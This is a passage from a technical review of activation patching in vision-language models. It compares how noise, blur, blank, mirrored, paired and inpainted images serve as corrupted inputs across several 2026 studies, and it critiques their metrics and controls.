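Adding noise to the pixels also lets researchers patch the vision encoder. *Where To Look?* began with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The paper added Gaussian noise to the photograph, again without stating the strength, and restored single tokens inside the encoder to measure how much of the original score returned. Each text described one region of the photograph, such as "the lady with the blue shirt".

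The study then compared each token's recovery score with how much the token overlapped the described region. Across 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062, about as weak as in the larger VLMs.

The study's measure of overlap, intersection over union, is poorly suited to single tokens. It divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a region 20 times its size gets only 0.05. One of the study's examples of a mismatch is a token with a recovery score of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but a patch entirely inside the target could also have an overlap of 0.049. Recording the fraction of each patch that lies inside the region would avoid this problem. The overall correlation might still be low, because the encoder's layers mix information between patches and a token in a late layer need not describe its own part of the image.

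The experiments on larger VLMs also show how much results from random noise can vary between runs. For DeepSeek-VL, the highest recovery score among the top-ranked tokens averaged 0.39 under diffusion noise, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across runs. Under blur, which is not random, it averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.006. A single draw of noise can give a misleading map, so researchers should average over several draws.

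### How strong the noise is

Suppose one dimension of the visual tokens has a variance of 1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 adds 9 to the variance, bringing it to 10 and the standard deviation to √10, or about 3.2. The original values then account for a tenth of the variance, and their correlation with the corrupted values is about 0.32.

This noise can still leave information about the whole scene. If the model averages 576 tokens, independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 on each token has a standard deviation of only 3/√576, or 0.125, in the average. A feature that most of the picture shares, such as a snowy setting, could survive the averaging, while a small dog that covers two tokens would be lost. The accuracy check by Liu and colleagues shows that the noise was strong enough for questions about objects, but a researcher studying whole scenes would have to repeat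 the check with questions about scenes.

The calculation also assumes that every dimension has the same variance. Liu and colleagues appear to use a single standard deviation for all the dimensions of an image's tokens. If a dimension normally varies by 0.1 when the overall standard deviation is 1, the noise is 30 times larger than that dimension's usual variation.

Palit and colleagues' noise would be stronger on this scale if they used a separate number for each entry. Multiplying values with mean 0 and variance 1 by noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 5 gives a variance of 26, or a standard deviation of about 5.1.

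Independent pixel noise is much weaker than its standard deviation suggests, because it averages out across neighbouring pixels. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, noise with a standard deviation of 50 typically changes the average brightness of a 14 by 14 pixel patch by only about 50/√196, or 3.6. The noise hides fine texture, but large shapes and broad areas of colour can remain visible.

### Before or after the vision encoder

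The five studies differ in where they apply noise, how they set its strength and what they measure.

| Study | Where the noise enters | Strength | Output measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and colleagues | Image vectors, after the encoder | Multiplied, ν = 5 | Probability of the right colour |
| Li and colleagues | Pixels | Not stated | Probability of "yes" |
| Liu and colleagues | Visual tokens, after the encoder | Added, three standard deviations | Logit difference |
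| *Where To Look?* (CLIP) | Pixels | Not stated | Match between image and text |
| Bhutani and colleagues | Pixels | Set by the drop in accuracy | Multiple-choice answer |

Adding noise after the encoder is useful for studying how the language model uses an image, and the researcher can add enough to hide almost any detail. However, the language model then receives random vectors that the encoder might never produce.

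With pixel noise, the corrupted visual tokens are the encoder's actual output for a grainy photograph. Researchers can also find out which parts of the encoder matter, which they can't do by adding noise after the encoder. Bhutani and colleagues ranked the encoder's tokens by their estimated influence on the answer. In four models, restoring the top 12 to 23 tokens gave half the recovery that came from restoring them all. Restoring tokens in random order took 4 to 15 times as many to reach the same point.

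The drawback is that two different losses become mixed. The encoder may fail to extract an object from the noisy image, or it may extract the object so weakly that it doesn't affect the language model's output. Patching the visual tokens at the language model's input can help separate these effects from problems that arise later.

### When noise is a reasonable choice

Noise is reasonable for finding where visual information of any kind enters the computation, or how far it has travelled by a given layer. It also suits experiments on individual visual tokens when no matching photograph exists. Paired photographs, like those Golovanevsky and colleagues tested on both BLIP and LLaVA, are better for finding the components that distinguish a puppy from a goat.

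For yes-or-no questions, the set should include equal numbers of present and absent objects. The researcher can then report how patching changes the answers to each kind of question, which reveals any general shift towards "yes" or "no". Bhutani and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with shuffled options.

The right noise strength depends on the purpose. Noise that reduces accuracy to chance, as in Liu and colleagues' study, is suitable for finding everything the model needs from the image. Bhutani and colleagues wanted to know how models cope with realistic damage, so they tested several levels of degradation and chose the lowest that cut accuracy by 15 percentage points. They then patched only the images where the model's answer changed from correct to wrong. The milder damage keeps the inputs closer to ordinary photographs, but the results cover only questions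 that moderate damage makes the model answer wrongly.

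## Blurred images and other graded degradations

Like noise, blur keeps the visual tokens of the clean and corrupted runs aligned. Ordinary Gaussian blur is also deterministic, so the researcher doesn't have to average over several draws. Blur differs from noise mainly in the information it removes.

### What blur removes

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The standard deviation of the weights, σ, determines how far the averaging reaches. Blur suppresses fine edges, small text and local texture but largely preserves the layout of the scene and the coarse structure of objects, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). It also preserves broad areas of colour.

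Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every λ pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). With σ = 2, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels keep about 4 percent of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 82 percent. With σ = 10, the 20-pixel stripes keep less than 1 percent, and stripes must repeat every 100 pixels to keep 82 percent.

The strength of the blur determines what the experiment tests. In the puppy photograph, mild blur would remove the texture of the fur but leave the ears and muzzle, so patching would find the parts of the model that use fur texture. Strong blur would leave only a pale shape on a green background, so patching would also find the parts that use the ears and muzzle. Even strong blur would often leave enough information to answer the colour questions that Palit and colleagues asked BLIP, because the average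 of many brown pixels is still brown.

The same σ removes different amounts of detail at different image sizes. A σ of 10 on a picture 224 pixels wide has the same effect as a σ of 40 on the same picture at 896 pixels. Severity scales also differ between papers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses σ itself as the blur severity, with values of 1, 2 and 4, while Bhutani and colleagues number their levels from 1 to 8.

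Blur and noise also seem to cause different problems for a model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9 percent to as much as 75.3 percent. Its accuracy on noisy photographs hardly changed, and fine-tuning on noise did little for blurred ones. They also compared the classifier's attention and internal features on clean and corrupted images, but they did no patching, so their comparison can't show which internal differences cause the errors.

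### Blur as a stand-in for deleted content

Earlier work on explaining image classifiers also used blur to represent missing content. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the smallest region of a photograph whose deletion would stop a classifier from recognizing the object. Photographs have no natural deleted state, so they considered three substitutes: an average colour, random noise, and blur with a σ of up to 10. The search sometimes found patterns that confused the network without hiding the object. In one photograph, it added sharp artificial shapes to the sky instead of covering a pole. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant colours and noise caused this more easily than blur, because they can create sharp colour contrasts, and used blur for most of their results. They also scored partly blurred images relative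 to the original and a fully blurred copy, much as the recovery score uses the clean and corrupted runs. They edited only the image and did not patch internal states.

### Fifteen corruptions in three vision encoders

In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) patched clean activations into runs on 15 kinds of corrupted image. Test-time adaptation means adjusting a model during use, without labelled examples, to handle inputs unlike its training data.

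They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B on RealWorldQA, a set of 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes. The corruptions came from a standard collection, and all were at severity 5, its strongest level:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

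On average, the corruptions lowered accuracy from 65.6 to 53.3 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 62.5 to 54.4 percent in InternVL3-2B and from 69.4 to 59.0 percent in Ovis2-4B.

To find where this damage could be repaired, Piórczyński and colleagues ran each model on a corrupted image and replaced the output of the attention or MLP submodule in one block of the vision encoder with its output for the clean image. Each patch covered all the image's tokens. They did this for every submodule, with 100 images per corruption. They calculated the recovery score from the margin, which is the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the wrong options.

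As a check, they also replaced the output of whole blocks, which always restored the clean margin exactly. This is expected, because the rest of the model receives the image only through that output. A single submodule only adds its output to the vectors passing through the block, so replacing that output leaves the rest of those vectors corrupted.

The best repair site depended on both the corruption and the model. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the first MLP was the main site for most of the damage from blur and digital corruptions, which Piórczyński and colleagues describe as low-frequency degradation. Attention submodules in the middle and at the end of the encoder generally helped across corruptions. Testing only blur could easily have made the first MLP look like the most important part of the encoder. No submodule in this model recovered more than about half of the lost margin.

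One possible explanation is that the first block works with small patches of pixels, where blur does most of its damage, and that an early repair benefits every later block. The same reasoning would apply to InternVL3-2B, but restoring that model's early submodules on their own made its answers worse under low-frequency corruptions. The model's repairable damage was spread thinly over the middle blocks.

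In Ovis2-4B, a group of attention submodules in the middle blocks and the MLPs of the final blocks helped with nearly all corruptions. The MLP of the last block appeared to restore almost the entire loss. Piórczyński and colleagues caution that they can't attribute this effect to the MLP in particular, because its output makes up most of the size of the vectors leaving the block. For example, if those vectors are the sum of a part of length 1 from earlier blocks and a part of length 9 from the MLP, patching the MLP replaces nearly the whole image representation, and replacing all of it guarantees full recovery. Comparing these sizes is easy and would also be worth doing for the first MLP of Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

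### Why the brightness scores were noisy

Corruptions at severity 5 reduce accuracy by different amounts. Changing the brightness lowered the three models' accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points, while changing the contrast lowered it by 10.2 to 15.5 points. Piórczyński and colleagues note that the recovery scores, which are divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted margins, are noisier when that gap is small, as it is for brightness.

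A small gap can have the wrong sign, because brightening a photograph may occasionally help the model. Suppose the margin is 3.0 on the clean image and 3.1 on the brightened one. A patch that lowers it to 2.9 scores (2.9 − 3.1) / (3.0 − 3.1) = 2. The patch made the answer less certain, but a score of 2 would normally mean that it restored twice as much as the corruption had removed.

Averaging scores over many images doesn't necessarily help. Suppose corruption lowers the margin on one image from 4 to 1 and a patch raises it to 2.5, a score of 0.5. On a second image, corruption lowers the margin from 3.0 to 2.9 and the same patch lowers it further to 2.7, a score of −2. The average score is −0.75, even though the patch restored 1.5 on the first image and removed only 0.2 on the second. Dividing the total change from patching by the total gap between clean and corrupted margins gives 1.3 /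 3.1, or 0.42. This is usually safer, and researchers should report the size of the gap alongside the score.

Another solution is to match the damage, as Bhutani and colleagues did with their 15-point target. They also counted how many answers a patch corrected instead of dividing margins. Of their 57 combinations of model, benchmark and degradation, 47 met the target after allowing for statistical error. Keeping only the images whose answers changed left 61 to 85 of 149 images on one benchmark, depending on the model.

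### A map of repairs is not a map of mechanisms

Piórczyński and colleagues wanted to know whether applying the same correction to every image could undo the damage from corruption, rather than how a model performs a particular task. Patching gave them an upper limit on what a correction at one place could achieve and helped them choose where to apply it. Their corrections recovered only about 1 percentage point of an average loss of 8 to 12 points. They attribute this small recovery to corruption changing each token of each image differently.

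This aim limits what the patching results can show. The questions cover many subjects, so a submodule with a high score might carry information about objects, text or positions, or it might just respond to sharp edges. Each patch also replaced all tokens at once, so the scores don't show which part of the picture mattered. To explain a behaviour, a researcher would have to use one type of question at a time, such as "Is this a puppy or a goat?", and check whether the same submodule matters less for other types.

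Piórczyński and colleagues also restored randomly chosen tokens in the last encoder block under Gaussian noise, and needed about a third of them to recover half of the loss. Choosing the tokens with the largest or most variable clean activations did not help. This result seems to conflict with that of Bhutani and colleagues, who recovered half of the effect of a full patch with only 12 to 23 encoder tokens.

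The difference probably comes from how the two teams chose tokens. Bhutani and colleagues ranked tokens by their estimated influence on the answer to each question, whereas Piórczyński and colleagues used criteria that depended on neither the question nor the corruption. A small set of tokens may therefore be enough to correct one answer, even though the damage is spread widely.

### Locating something with a blurred image

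At least two studies have used blurred images in the corrupted run to locate something inside a VLM. In one of them, *Where To Look?*, the recovery scores changed with the corruption but the main finding did not. The highest recovery score among the top-ranked tokens in LLaVA-1.5 averaged 0.95 under diffusion noise and 0.64 under blur, while in Qwen-2.5 it averaged 0.54 under diffusion noise and 0.80 under blur. LLaVA-1.5 therefore seems to depend more on a single token under diffusion noise, and Qwen-2.5 under blur, although the scores under diffusion noise also varied considerably between runs.

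For SmolVLM, which had only one run, the corresponding score under blur was −0.49. This is strange because the best token should score at least 0, the score of a token with no effect. One possible cause is division by a small gap.

In the other study, by Bhutani and colleagues, the type of degradation made little difference to the layer at which restoring all the image tokens stopped working. For any one model, that layer differed by at most 1.44 layers between blur, noise and low light on one benchmark, and by at most 1.10 on another. The models had 28 to 48 layers.

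This is consistent with the finding that the best repair site in a vision encoder depends on the corruption. Restoring all the image tokens repairs any kind of damage, so the experiment measures how long the language model keeps using those tokens. Restoring one submodule measures that submodule's contribution, which can depend on what kind of information is missing.

Neither study uses the strength of the blur to separate kinds of visual information. *Where To Look?* compares blur with another corruption, and Bhutani and colleagues did not test every severity in their layer-by-layer experiments. Running the same patches at several values of σ could show which components matter once small text becomes unreadable and which matter only after large shapes disappear. This would separate information by its size in the picture but would not isolate a single concept, because the clean and corrupted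 images would still differ in many details.

Another limitation is that patching needs a clean version of the same photograph. Researchers can make a matching pair by darkening a picture, but a real photograph taken at night has no bright counterpart. For 543 real low-light photographs, Bhutani and colleagues instead replaced the image tokens with those from a plain gray picture and looked for the layer after which this no longer changed the answer. On average, this layer came 2.25 to 2.57 layers earlier than in the same test on clean benchmark images. The photographs and the task also differed between the two tests, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from the darkness.

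## Random-noise, blank and mirrored images in one study

Noise and blur leave part of the photograph intact. Salazar and colleagues instead replaced the whole photograph with random pixels or a blank image, and in other experiments flipped it left to right. Because they tested these designs on the same models and tasks, their results show how much the choice of altered image can change the conclusion.

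### Two routes from the image to the answer

Salazar and colleagues wanted to know how visual information reaches the last token. It can pass straight from the visual tokens to the last token (the direct route) or go through the words of the question first (the text-mediated route). Earlier studies had disagreed about which route VLMs use.

They tested Qwen3-VL-4B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-4B on drawn shapes and natural photographs, with three tasks:

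- Recognition: naming an object, as in "What is the person holding?"
- Relations: saying where one object is in relation to another.
- Localization: saying where an object is in the image.

Their first experiment used pairs of images with different answers to the same question. They ran the model on one image and overwrote the states of all the text tokens, in every layer, with states from a run on the other image. The visual tokens and text tokens then conflicted, so they could tell from the answer which ones the last token relied on. On natural photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B followed the text tokens in 91.4 percent of the relations pairs and 89.9 percent of the localization pairs, but in only 3.3 percent of the recognition pairs, so recognition seems to use the direct route.

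### Replacing the photograph with random pixels

In the second experiment, the model received an image of random pixels. Salazar and colleagues again overwrote the text tokens' states in every layer, this time with those from the run on the original photograph. Qwen3-VL-4B then answered correctly for 81.9 percent of the recognition images, although the same kind of patch had almost no effect when the other image was a real photograph.

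The puppy and goat example shows how both results can be true. If the text tokens come from the puppy run and the visual tokens from the goat run, the last token uses the visual tokens and the model answers "goat". If the visual tokens come from random pixels, they contain no information about an animal, and the last token uses the text tokens instead. The text tokens contain information about the puppy in both cases, but the model doesn't normally rely on them for this task.

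Salazar and colleagues call the text route a fallback, and they confirmed this without altering any image. When they blocked the last token's attention to the visual tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B's recognition accuracy stayed the same for drawn shapes and rose by 1.4 points for photographs. A researcher who ran only the random-pixel experiment could easily have concluded that recognition normally goes through the text.

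The choice of metric also affected the results. For localization with drawn shapes, patching the text tokens into the random-pixel run gave an accuracy of 100 percent but a recovery score of only 0.08. Accuracy compared only the four allowed answers, while the recovery score used the right answer's probability among all words. The model's most probable word was "center" for 399 of the 400 images.

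Without patching, the model's top answer to the same question was "now" for all 400 random-pixel images. Salazar and colleagues treat this as an unrelated word, but it could be the first token of "nowhere", a sensible answer when the image doesn't contain the shape. Letting the model produce one more token would show whether it is.

### How robust the recovery is

Salazar and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B with plain black and white pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after patching, for natural photographs that the model originally answered correctly.

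| Task | Images | Random pixels | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 144 | 81.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Relations | 1,361 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| Localization | 1,897 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 96.1 |

On drawn shapes, all three types of corrupted image gave 100 percent recovery. Salazar and colleagues conclude that recovery is robust to the choice of corruption. This fits the results for relations and localization, which differ by less than one percentage point, but the results for recognition differ by almost ten.

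The model failed on 26 of the 144 images with random pixels and on 12 with black ones, a gap of 14 images. Even if the two sets of failures had no images in common, a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in 30, so it is probably real.

The gap also can't come from missing information, because none of the three pictures shows the object and the patched text states are the same in all three runs. The random pixels must have affected the answer either through the last token's attention to the visual tokens or through the formatting markers in the prompt, which Salazar and colleagues did not patch. The gap suggests that random pixels supply a weak competing signal, although they argue that a corrupted image supplies none. Such a signal would matter most for recognition, where the last token normally takes information directly from the visual tokens. When the prompt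 listed the possible answers, which makes the model rely more on the text route, recovery with random pixels rose to 99.3 percent.

The study's main conclusion holds despite the gap. With a black image and no patching, Qwen3-VL-4B named the right object in only 9.6 percent of the photographs, so the text tokens contain most of what the model needs.

However, the check doesn't show that the three pictures are interchangeable in other patching experiments. Overwriting every text token in every layer erases the altered picture's effect on how the model processes the text. Only the visual tokens, the last token and the formatting markers can still differ between runs. If a researcher instead restores a single attention head in layer 12, all the other components still process the altered picture, so any difference between random pixels and black can affect the answer.

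The studies of degraded photographs fit this pattern, since the type of damage mattered much more when Piórczyński and colleagues restored single submodules than when Bhutani and colleagues restored all the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues compared the three pictures on only one model, and did not do so layer by layer or head by head.

### Mirrored photographs

For relations and localization in natural photographs, Salazar and colleagues made the second image by flipping the first one horizontally and swapping the answers "left" and "right". They used only questions with one of those answers, and kept only the pairs where the model answered correctly for both images. For Qwen3-VL-4B, this left 959 pairs for relations and 1,770 for localization.

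Mirroring an image keeps its objects, colours, lighting and number of visual tokens, and the result still looks like an ordinary photograph. Unlike a blank image, a mirrored one also has a definite answer, so if the cup was on the left, the model favours "right" in the corrupted run.

The filter removes pairs where the model ignores the image. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71.0 percent of the left-right questions, although "left" was correct for only 47.8 percent. A model that always answers "left" gets only one image of each pair right. The drawback is that the remaining questions differ between models. Of the 383 questions in the same benchmark, 344 passed for Qwen3-VL-4B and only 186 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

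Mirrored images are useful only for questions whose answer depends on left and right. Mirroring a photograph of a puppy barely changes the probability of the answer "puppy", so the recovery score, which divides by that change, has a denominator near zero. The same problem affects a control experiment in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which copied states from mirrored photographs and, for comparison, from recoloured ones. With the recoloured photographs, the scores for "left" and "right" ranged from about −20 to 20. These scores mostly reflect a small denominator, because recolouring hardly changed the left-right answer, though Kang and colleagues present the contrast as evidence that mirroring isolates spatial information. Reporting the change in probability without dividing it would have made the control clearer.

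A vertical flip could work for questions about up and down, but it turns the scene upside down. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about equally accurate on left-right and up-down questions with the original images, at 90.1 and 89.5 percent. It answered 85 percent of the left-right questions correctly both before and after a horizontal flip, but only 65 percent of the up-down questions correctly both before and after a vertical flip.

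### What a flip changes besides the answer

Flipping a photograph moves its contents, so a visual token usually covers a different part of the scene in each run. Salazar and colleagues avoided this problem by patching all the visual tokens together.

Cui and colleagues point out that a flip changes the contents of each patch, the position code that the vision encoder attaches to those contents, and the order in which the visual tokens enter the language model. To separate these changes, they left the pixels alone and mirrored only the encoder's column positions. Qwen3-VL-4B then gave the answer for the flipped photograph on 89.6 percent of the questions, compared with 6.3 percent when they changed nothing. Mirroring only the order of the visual tokens changed 0.3 percent of the answers that the model had got right on both the original and the flipped photographs.

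Part of the effect of mirroring the positions comes simply from disrupting them. Shifting the columns by half the image width, without mirroring them, still changed 77.6 percent of those answers. Even so, the results suggest that patching with mirrored pairs mainly traces position information from the vision encoder, and that the changed token order matters little in this model.

Mirroring a photograph can also change details unrelated to the question. *Visual Chirality* (2020) showed that neural networks can often detect mirroring from writing, watches, shirt collars and faces. A shop sign becomes hard to read when reversed, so a component that processes text will behave differently in the two runs. Measuring the difference between the logits of "left" and "right" should filter out most such components, but excluding photographs with visible writing is a simple extra precaution.

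Salazar and colleagues report that flipping did not make the questions harder, since accuracy was similar on original and flipped images. Their published figures give only one accuracy per dataset, so readers can't compare the two.

### An average image

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, used another kind of uninformative input to find the attention heads that drive particular features. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal states that responds to something specific, such as one object being on top of another. They used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from gradients instead of running each one.

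For the corrupted run, they averaged the visual tokens of 256 images from a general question-answering dataset and put the average at every image position in the first layer of the language model. The estimated layer effects peaked in the middle of the network, and some of the same heads ranked highly for several spatial features.

Replacing every visual token with the average token preserves only the mean of the tokens, although Batra and colleagues write that it suppresses the content of the image while preserving the statistics of visual tokens. For example, if half of the tokens are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), which matches none of them and has a length of 2.8 instead of 4. Using the same vector everywhere also removes all variation between tokens, including any position information that the encoder would add to the tokens of a blank picture.

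They calculated the gradients once in the clean run and once in the corrupted run, and the top heads were largely the same. Of the three features they show in detail, two had two of the top three heads in common, and the third had only one. Both calculations used the same average token, so the agreement doesn't show that a black picture or random pixels would give the same top heads.

### Choosing a version of "no image"

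Researchers often need some picture even when they want none. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a study of vision benchmarks, used a black image for its "no image" condition because some models don't accept a question without a picture. The alternatives remove the photograph in different ways:

| Input | Passes through the vision encoder | What it may add or leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | Yes | Fine texture, which varies from draw to draw |
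| Black or white | Yes | A definite colour |
| Average visual token | No | Whatever most of the reference images share |

A black picture is therefore a poor choice for Palit and colleagues' colour questions, because "black" is a possible answer. Random pixels don't suggest one colour, but a model may treat them as a surface or pattern. An average token is the same in every run, but it depends on the reference images and could favour common answers. Inserting it also requires access to the model's internals, whereas a black picture works with any model that accepts images. Liu and colleagues needed a separate adapter for each model family to alter visual tokens.

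Batra and colleagues also measured how strongly their features responded when they replaced the image and kept the text the same. In PaliGemma 2, a plain gray image lowered the average response of features for reading text by 36.8 percent, and random pixels lowered it by 28.7 percent. For features linked to unsafe requests, the drops were 21.8 and 8.6 percent. Batra and colleagues describe gray as the most disruptive throughout, but in their own figures the response of spatial features fell less with gray (8.3 percent) than with random pixels (13.2 percent). Which image disrupts more depends on the type of feature, so a researcher can't compensate for the choice of image by adjusting its strength.

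The size of the change to the visual tokens is also a poor guide. In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling an image's visual tokens altered the input vectors more than any other corruption they tested, but hardly changed the states in the early layers. Accuracy without any patch remains the better check. Researchers patching single heads or layers should also repeat the experiment with a second kind of uninformative image, because a component that appears in the results with a black image but not with random pixels may be responding to the replacement image itself.

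## Paired photographs that differ in one concept: NOTICE on BLIP and LLaVA

Mirrored photographs suit only questions about left and right. For questions about what a photograph shows, Golovanevsky and colleagues used a second photograph of something else, such as the goat instead of the puppy. Their method, NOTICE ("Gaussian-Noise-free Text-Image Corruption and Evaluation"), also swaps words in the question, so they could corrupt either the image or the text and compare the results.

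NOTICE first called its paired photographs "Semantic Minimal Pairs" and later "Semantic Image Pairs". In linguistics, a minimal pair is two items that differ in only one element, such as "bat" and "pat". Two photographs almost never meet that standard, so the later name is more accurate.

### Three sources of pairs

The pairs came from three datasets. SVO-Probes tests whether models understand verbs. It describes each photograph with a subject, a verb and an object, and gives a counterpart with a different meaning for each word. Some of the contrasts are subtle, such as "woman" and "girl".

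MIT-States contains photographs of things in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings. The dataset has no ready-made counterparts, so Golovanevsky and colleagues chose them by hand. They sorted the states into colour, shape and texture and picked each wrong option from these categories. They also grouped near-synonyms such as "huge" and "large", so that the wrong option wouldn't mean almost the same as the right one.

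The third dataset, FER-2013, contains small photographs of faces with seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Golovanevsky and colleagues grouped these into positive, negative and neutral, and chose the wrong option from an opposing group. This should rule out a choice between "angry" and "sad", although they mention that contrast elsewhere as difficult.

Every question named both options, like "Is this a puppy or a goat?" Because SVO-Probes lists its words uninflected, Golovanevsky and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo correct the grammar of those questions. They used 500 items per task, all of which the model being tested answered correctly. On one graphics card, a patching experiment took 10 to 12 hours with BLIP and 90 to 96 hours with LLaVA.

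| Dataset | What differs within a pair | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | Subject, verb or object | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | State of an object | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial expressions | Emotion | 66.1% | 79.3% |

### What the accuracy filter does to the sample

Patching can't restore a right answer that the model never gave, so it makes sense to keep only the questions it answers correctly. For BLIP on SVO-Probes, this leaves an unusual sample, because the model's accuracy is 16.1 percent and finding 500 correct answers takes about 3,100 questions.

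Guessing between two options would give about 50 percent, so BLIP probably often produced an answer that matched neither. Answers had to match exactly, including capital letters and verb form, so "sit" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "sitting". Some of the rejected answers may therefore have been right in substance, and the filter favours questions that BLIP answers in the expected form. This could leave fewer verbs in a dataset designed to test them. Comparing the logits of the two options would have avoided the wording problem and probably kept more questions.

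As with the mirrored pairs, the filter leaves each model with a different set of questions. BLIP's questions come from about a sixth of SVO-Probes and LLaVA's from about two fifths, so using only questions that both models answered correctly would make their patching results easier to compare.

Lucky guesses are another problem. They dilute the results, because changing the face has no consistent effect on an answer that didn't depend on it. LLaVA was wrong on 20.7 percent of the faces. If it always picks one of the two facial expressions and guesses at random when it can't tell, it also guessed right on about 20.7 percent, so about a quarter of its correct answers were luck. Requiring a correct answer for both images, as Salazar and colleagues did, would remove about half of the lucky guesses if the model guesses independently each time.

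### Pairs, noise and inpainting on BLIP

Golovanevsky and colleagues compared three ways of altering the SVO-Probes photographs for BLIP: swapping in the paired photograph, adding Gaussian noise as Palit and colleagues did, and repainting part of the photograph with a generative model. They restored the output of one attention or MLP module at a time and plotted the effects as heat maps.

| Altered image | What changes | MLP layers that stand out |
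|---|---|---|
| Paired photograph | The concept, and usually background and pose | Early and middle |
| Inpainted photograph | Mainly the repainted region | Similar to paired photographs |
| Gaussian noise | All of the image's vectors | Last only |

The attention modules showed no meaningful pattern with noise either. With paired photographs, restoring self-attention had its strongest effect at the question token for the right answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable for this purpose.

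Golovanevsky and colleagues compared the heat maps by eye. They did not calculate a correlation between the maps, count how many top layers two maps share, or estimate how much a map would vary with a different sample of questions. This matters most for the claim that pairs and inpainting give "highly similar" results, because two maps can look alike and still rank the layers differently.

A heat map can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose the middle layers have an effect of 0.05 under both corruptions, but the last layer has an effect of 0.6 under noise and 0.05 under paired photographs. If each map's colours run from zero to its own maximum, the middle layers will look blank under noise and bright under paired photographs. Raw probability differences are also hard to compare, because a corruption that lowers the answer's probability further leaves more room for large effects. A table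 of recovery scores by layer would avoid both problems.

Even so, a pattern limited to the last layer is a striking contrast, and it matches what Palit and colleagues found with noise. One explanation for their result was that BLIP's later layers attend to the corrupted image again and undo the effect of restoring an earlier state. But with paired photographs too, the later layers still attend to the goat after a researcher restores a state from the puppy run, and the goat is a more specific competing signal than noise. Repeated attention to the altered image therefore can't fully explain why noise hides the middle layers' effects.

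Another possible explanation is the size of the noisy vectors. If the noise was as strong as in the original BLIP experiment and used a separate random number for each entry, it made typical entries about five times as large. The cross-attention layers could then add unusually large vectors to the question tokens, and one restored MLP output would be small in comparison. Repeating the experiment with weaker noise, or rescaling the noisy vectors to their original length, would test this.

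The result also doesn't extend to every kind of noise. Li and colleagues added noise to the pixels of photographs given to LLaVA and found strong effects for attention at the last token in the middle layers. Experiments with paired photographs identified a similar region of LLaVA, as described below.

### How the inpainted images were made

Stable Diffusion generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text prompt. Its inpainting version repaints only a masked region and takes the rest from an existing picture. Golovanevsky and colleagues used the model stable-diffusion-2-inpainting as follows:

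1. They took the clean photograph and a contour mask, which outlines the region to replace.
2. They wrote a prompt beginning "a picture of", followed by the subject, verb and object of the altered scene. To put a man who was sitting on sand onto a chair, the prompt would name the man, the sitting and the chair.
3. They set the sampler, a common method called DDIM, to 120 (presumably the number of steps) and the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt, to 8.

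The results came closest to the dataset's own paired photographs when the descriptions used simple words, such as "grass" instead of "meadow". In other cases, the picture differed from the clean photograph in more than the intended concept. The generator also sometimes added artifacts, such as extra fingers on a hand, and the quality varied because generation is random.

Objects are probably easier to change than verbs. If a man is sitting on sand, replacing the sand with a chair can leave him nearly unchanged, but making him run means repainting his whole body. His clothes and face may change as well, and then the pair no longer isolates the verb.

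The unmasked area may also differ slightly, because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture and decompressing it can change pixels outside the mask. The experimenter can paste the original pixels back, but this may leave a visible edge.

A simple control would be to repaint the same region with the original description, so that the man still sits on sand, and use this picture in the clean run. The clean and corrupted pictures then both contain generated content, so the difference between them is closer to the intended one. Patching between the original photograph and its repainted copy would measure the effect of the repainting itself. A component with a large effect in this test probably responds to artifacts.

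### The attention heads in each model

Golovanevsky and colleagues then patched single attention heads. They called a head "universal" if its effect on the logit difference was more than two standard deviations above the average in all three tasks. They also distinguished between heads that mattered when they altered the image, when they swapped words, or in both cases.

Passing the threshold in one task is weak evidence. If the effects followed a normal distribution, about 2 percent of heads would pass in any one task, or roughly 23 of LLaVA's 1,024. Only about 0.01 heads would be expected to pass in three independent tasks by chance, so the main finding is the consistency across tasks. This consistency doesn't show that a universal head processes visual content. In all three tasks, the model chooses between two named options, so a head that carries the chosen option to the answer would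 also pass.

In BLIP, three cross-attention heads were universal. The names give the layer and head, counting from zero:

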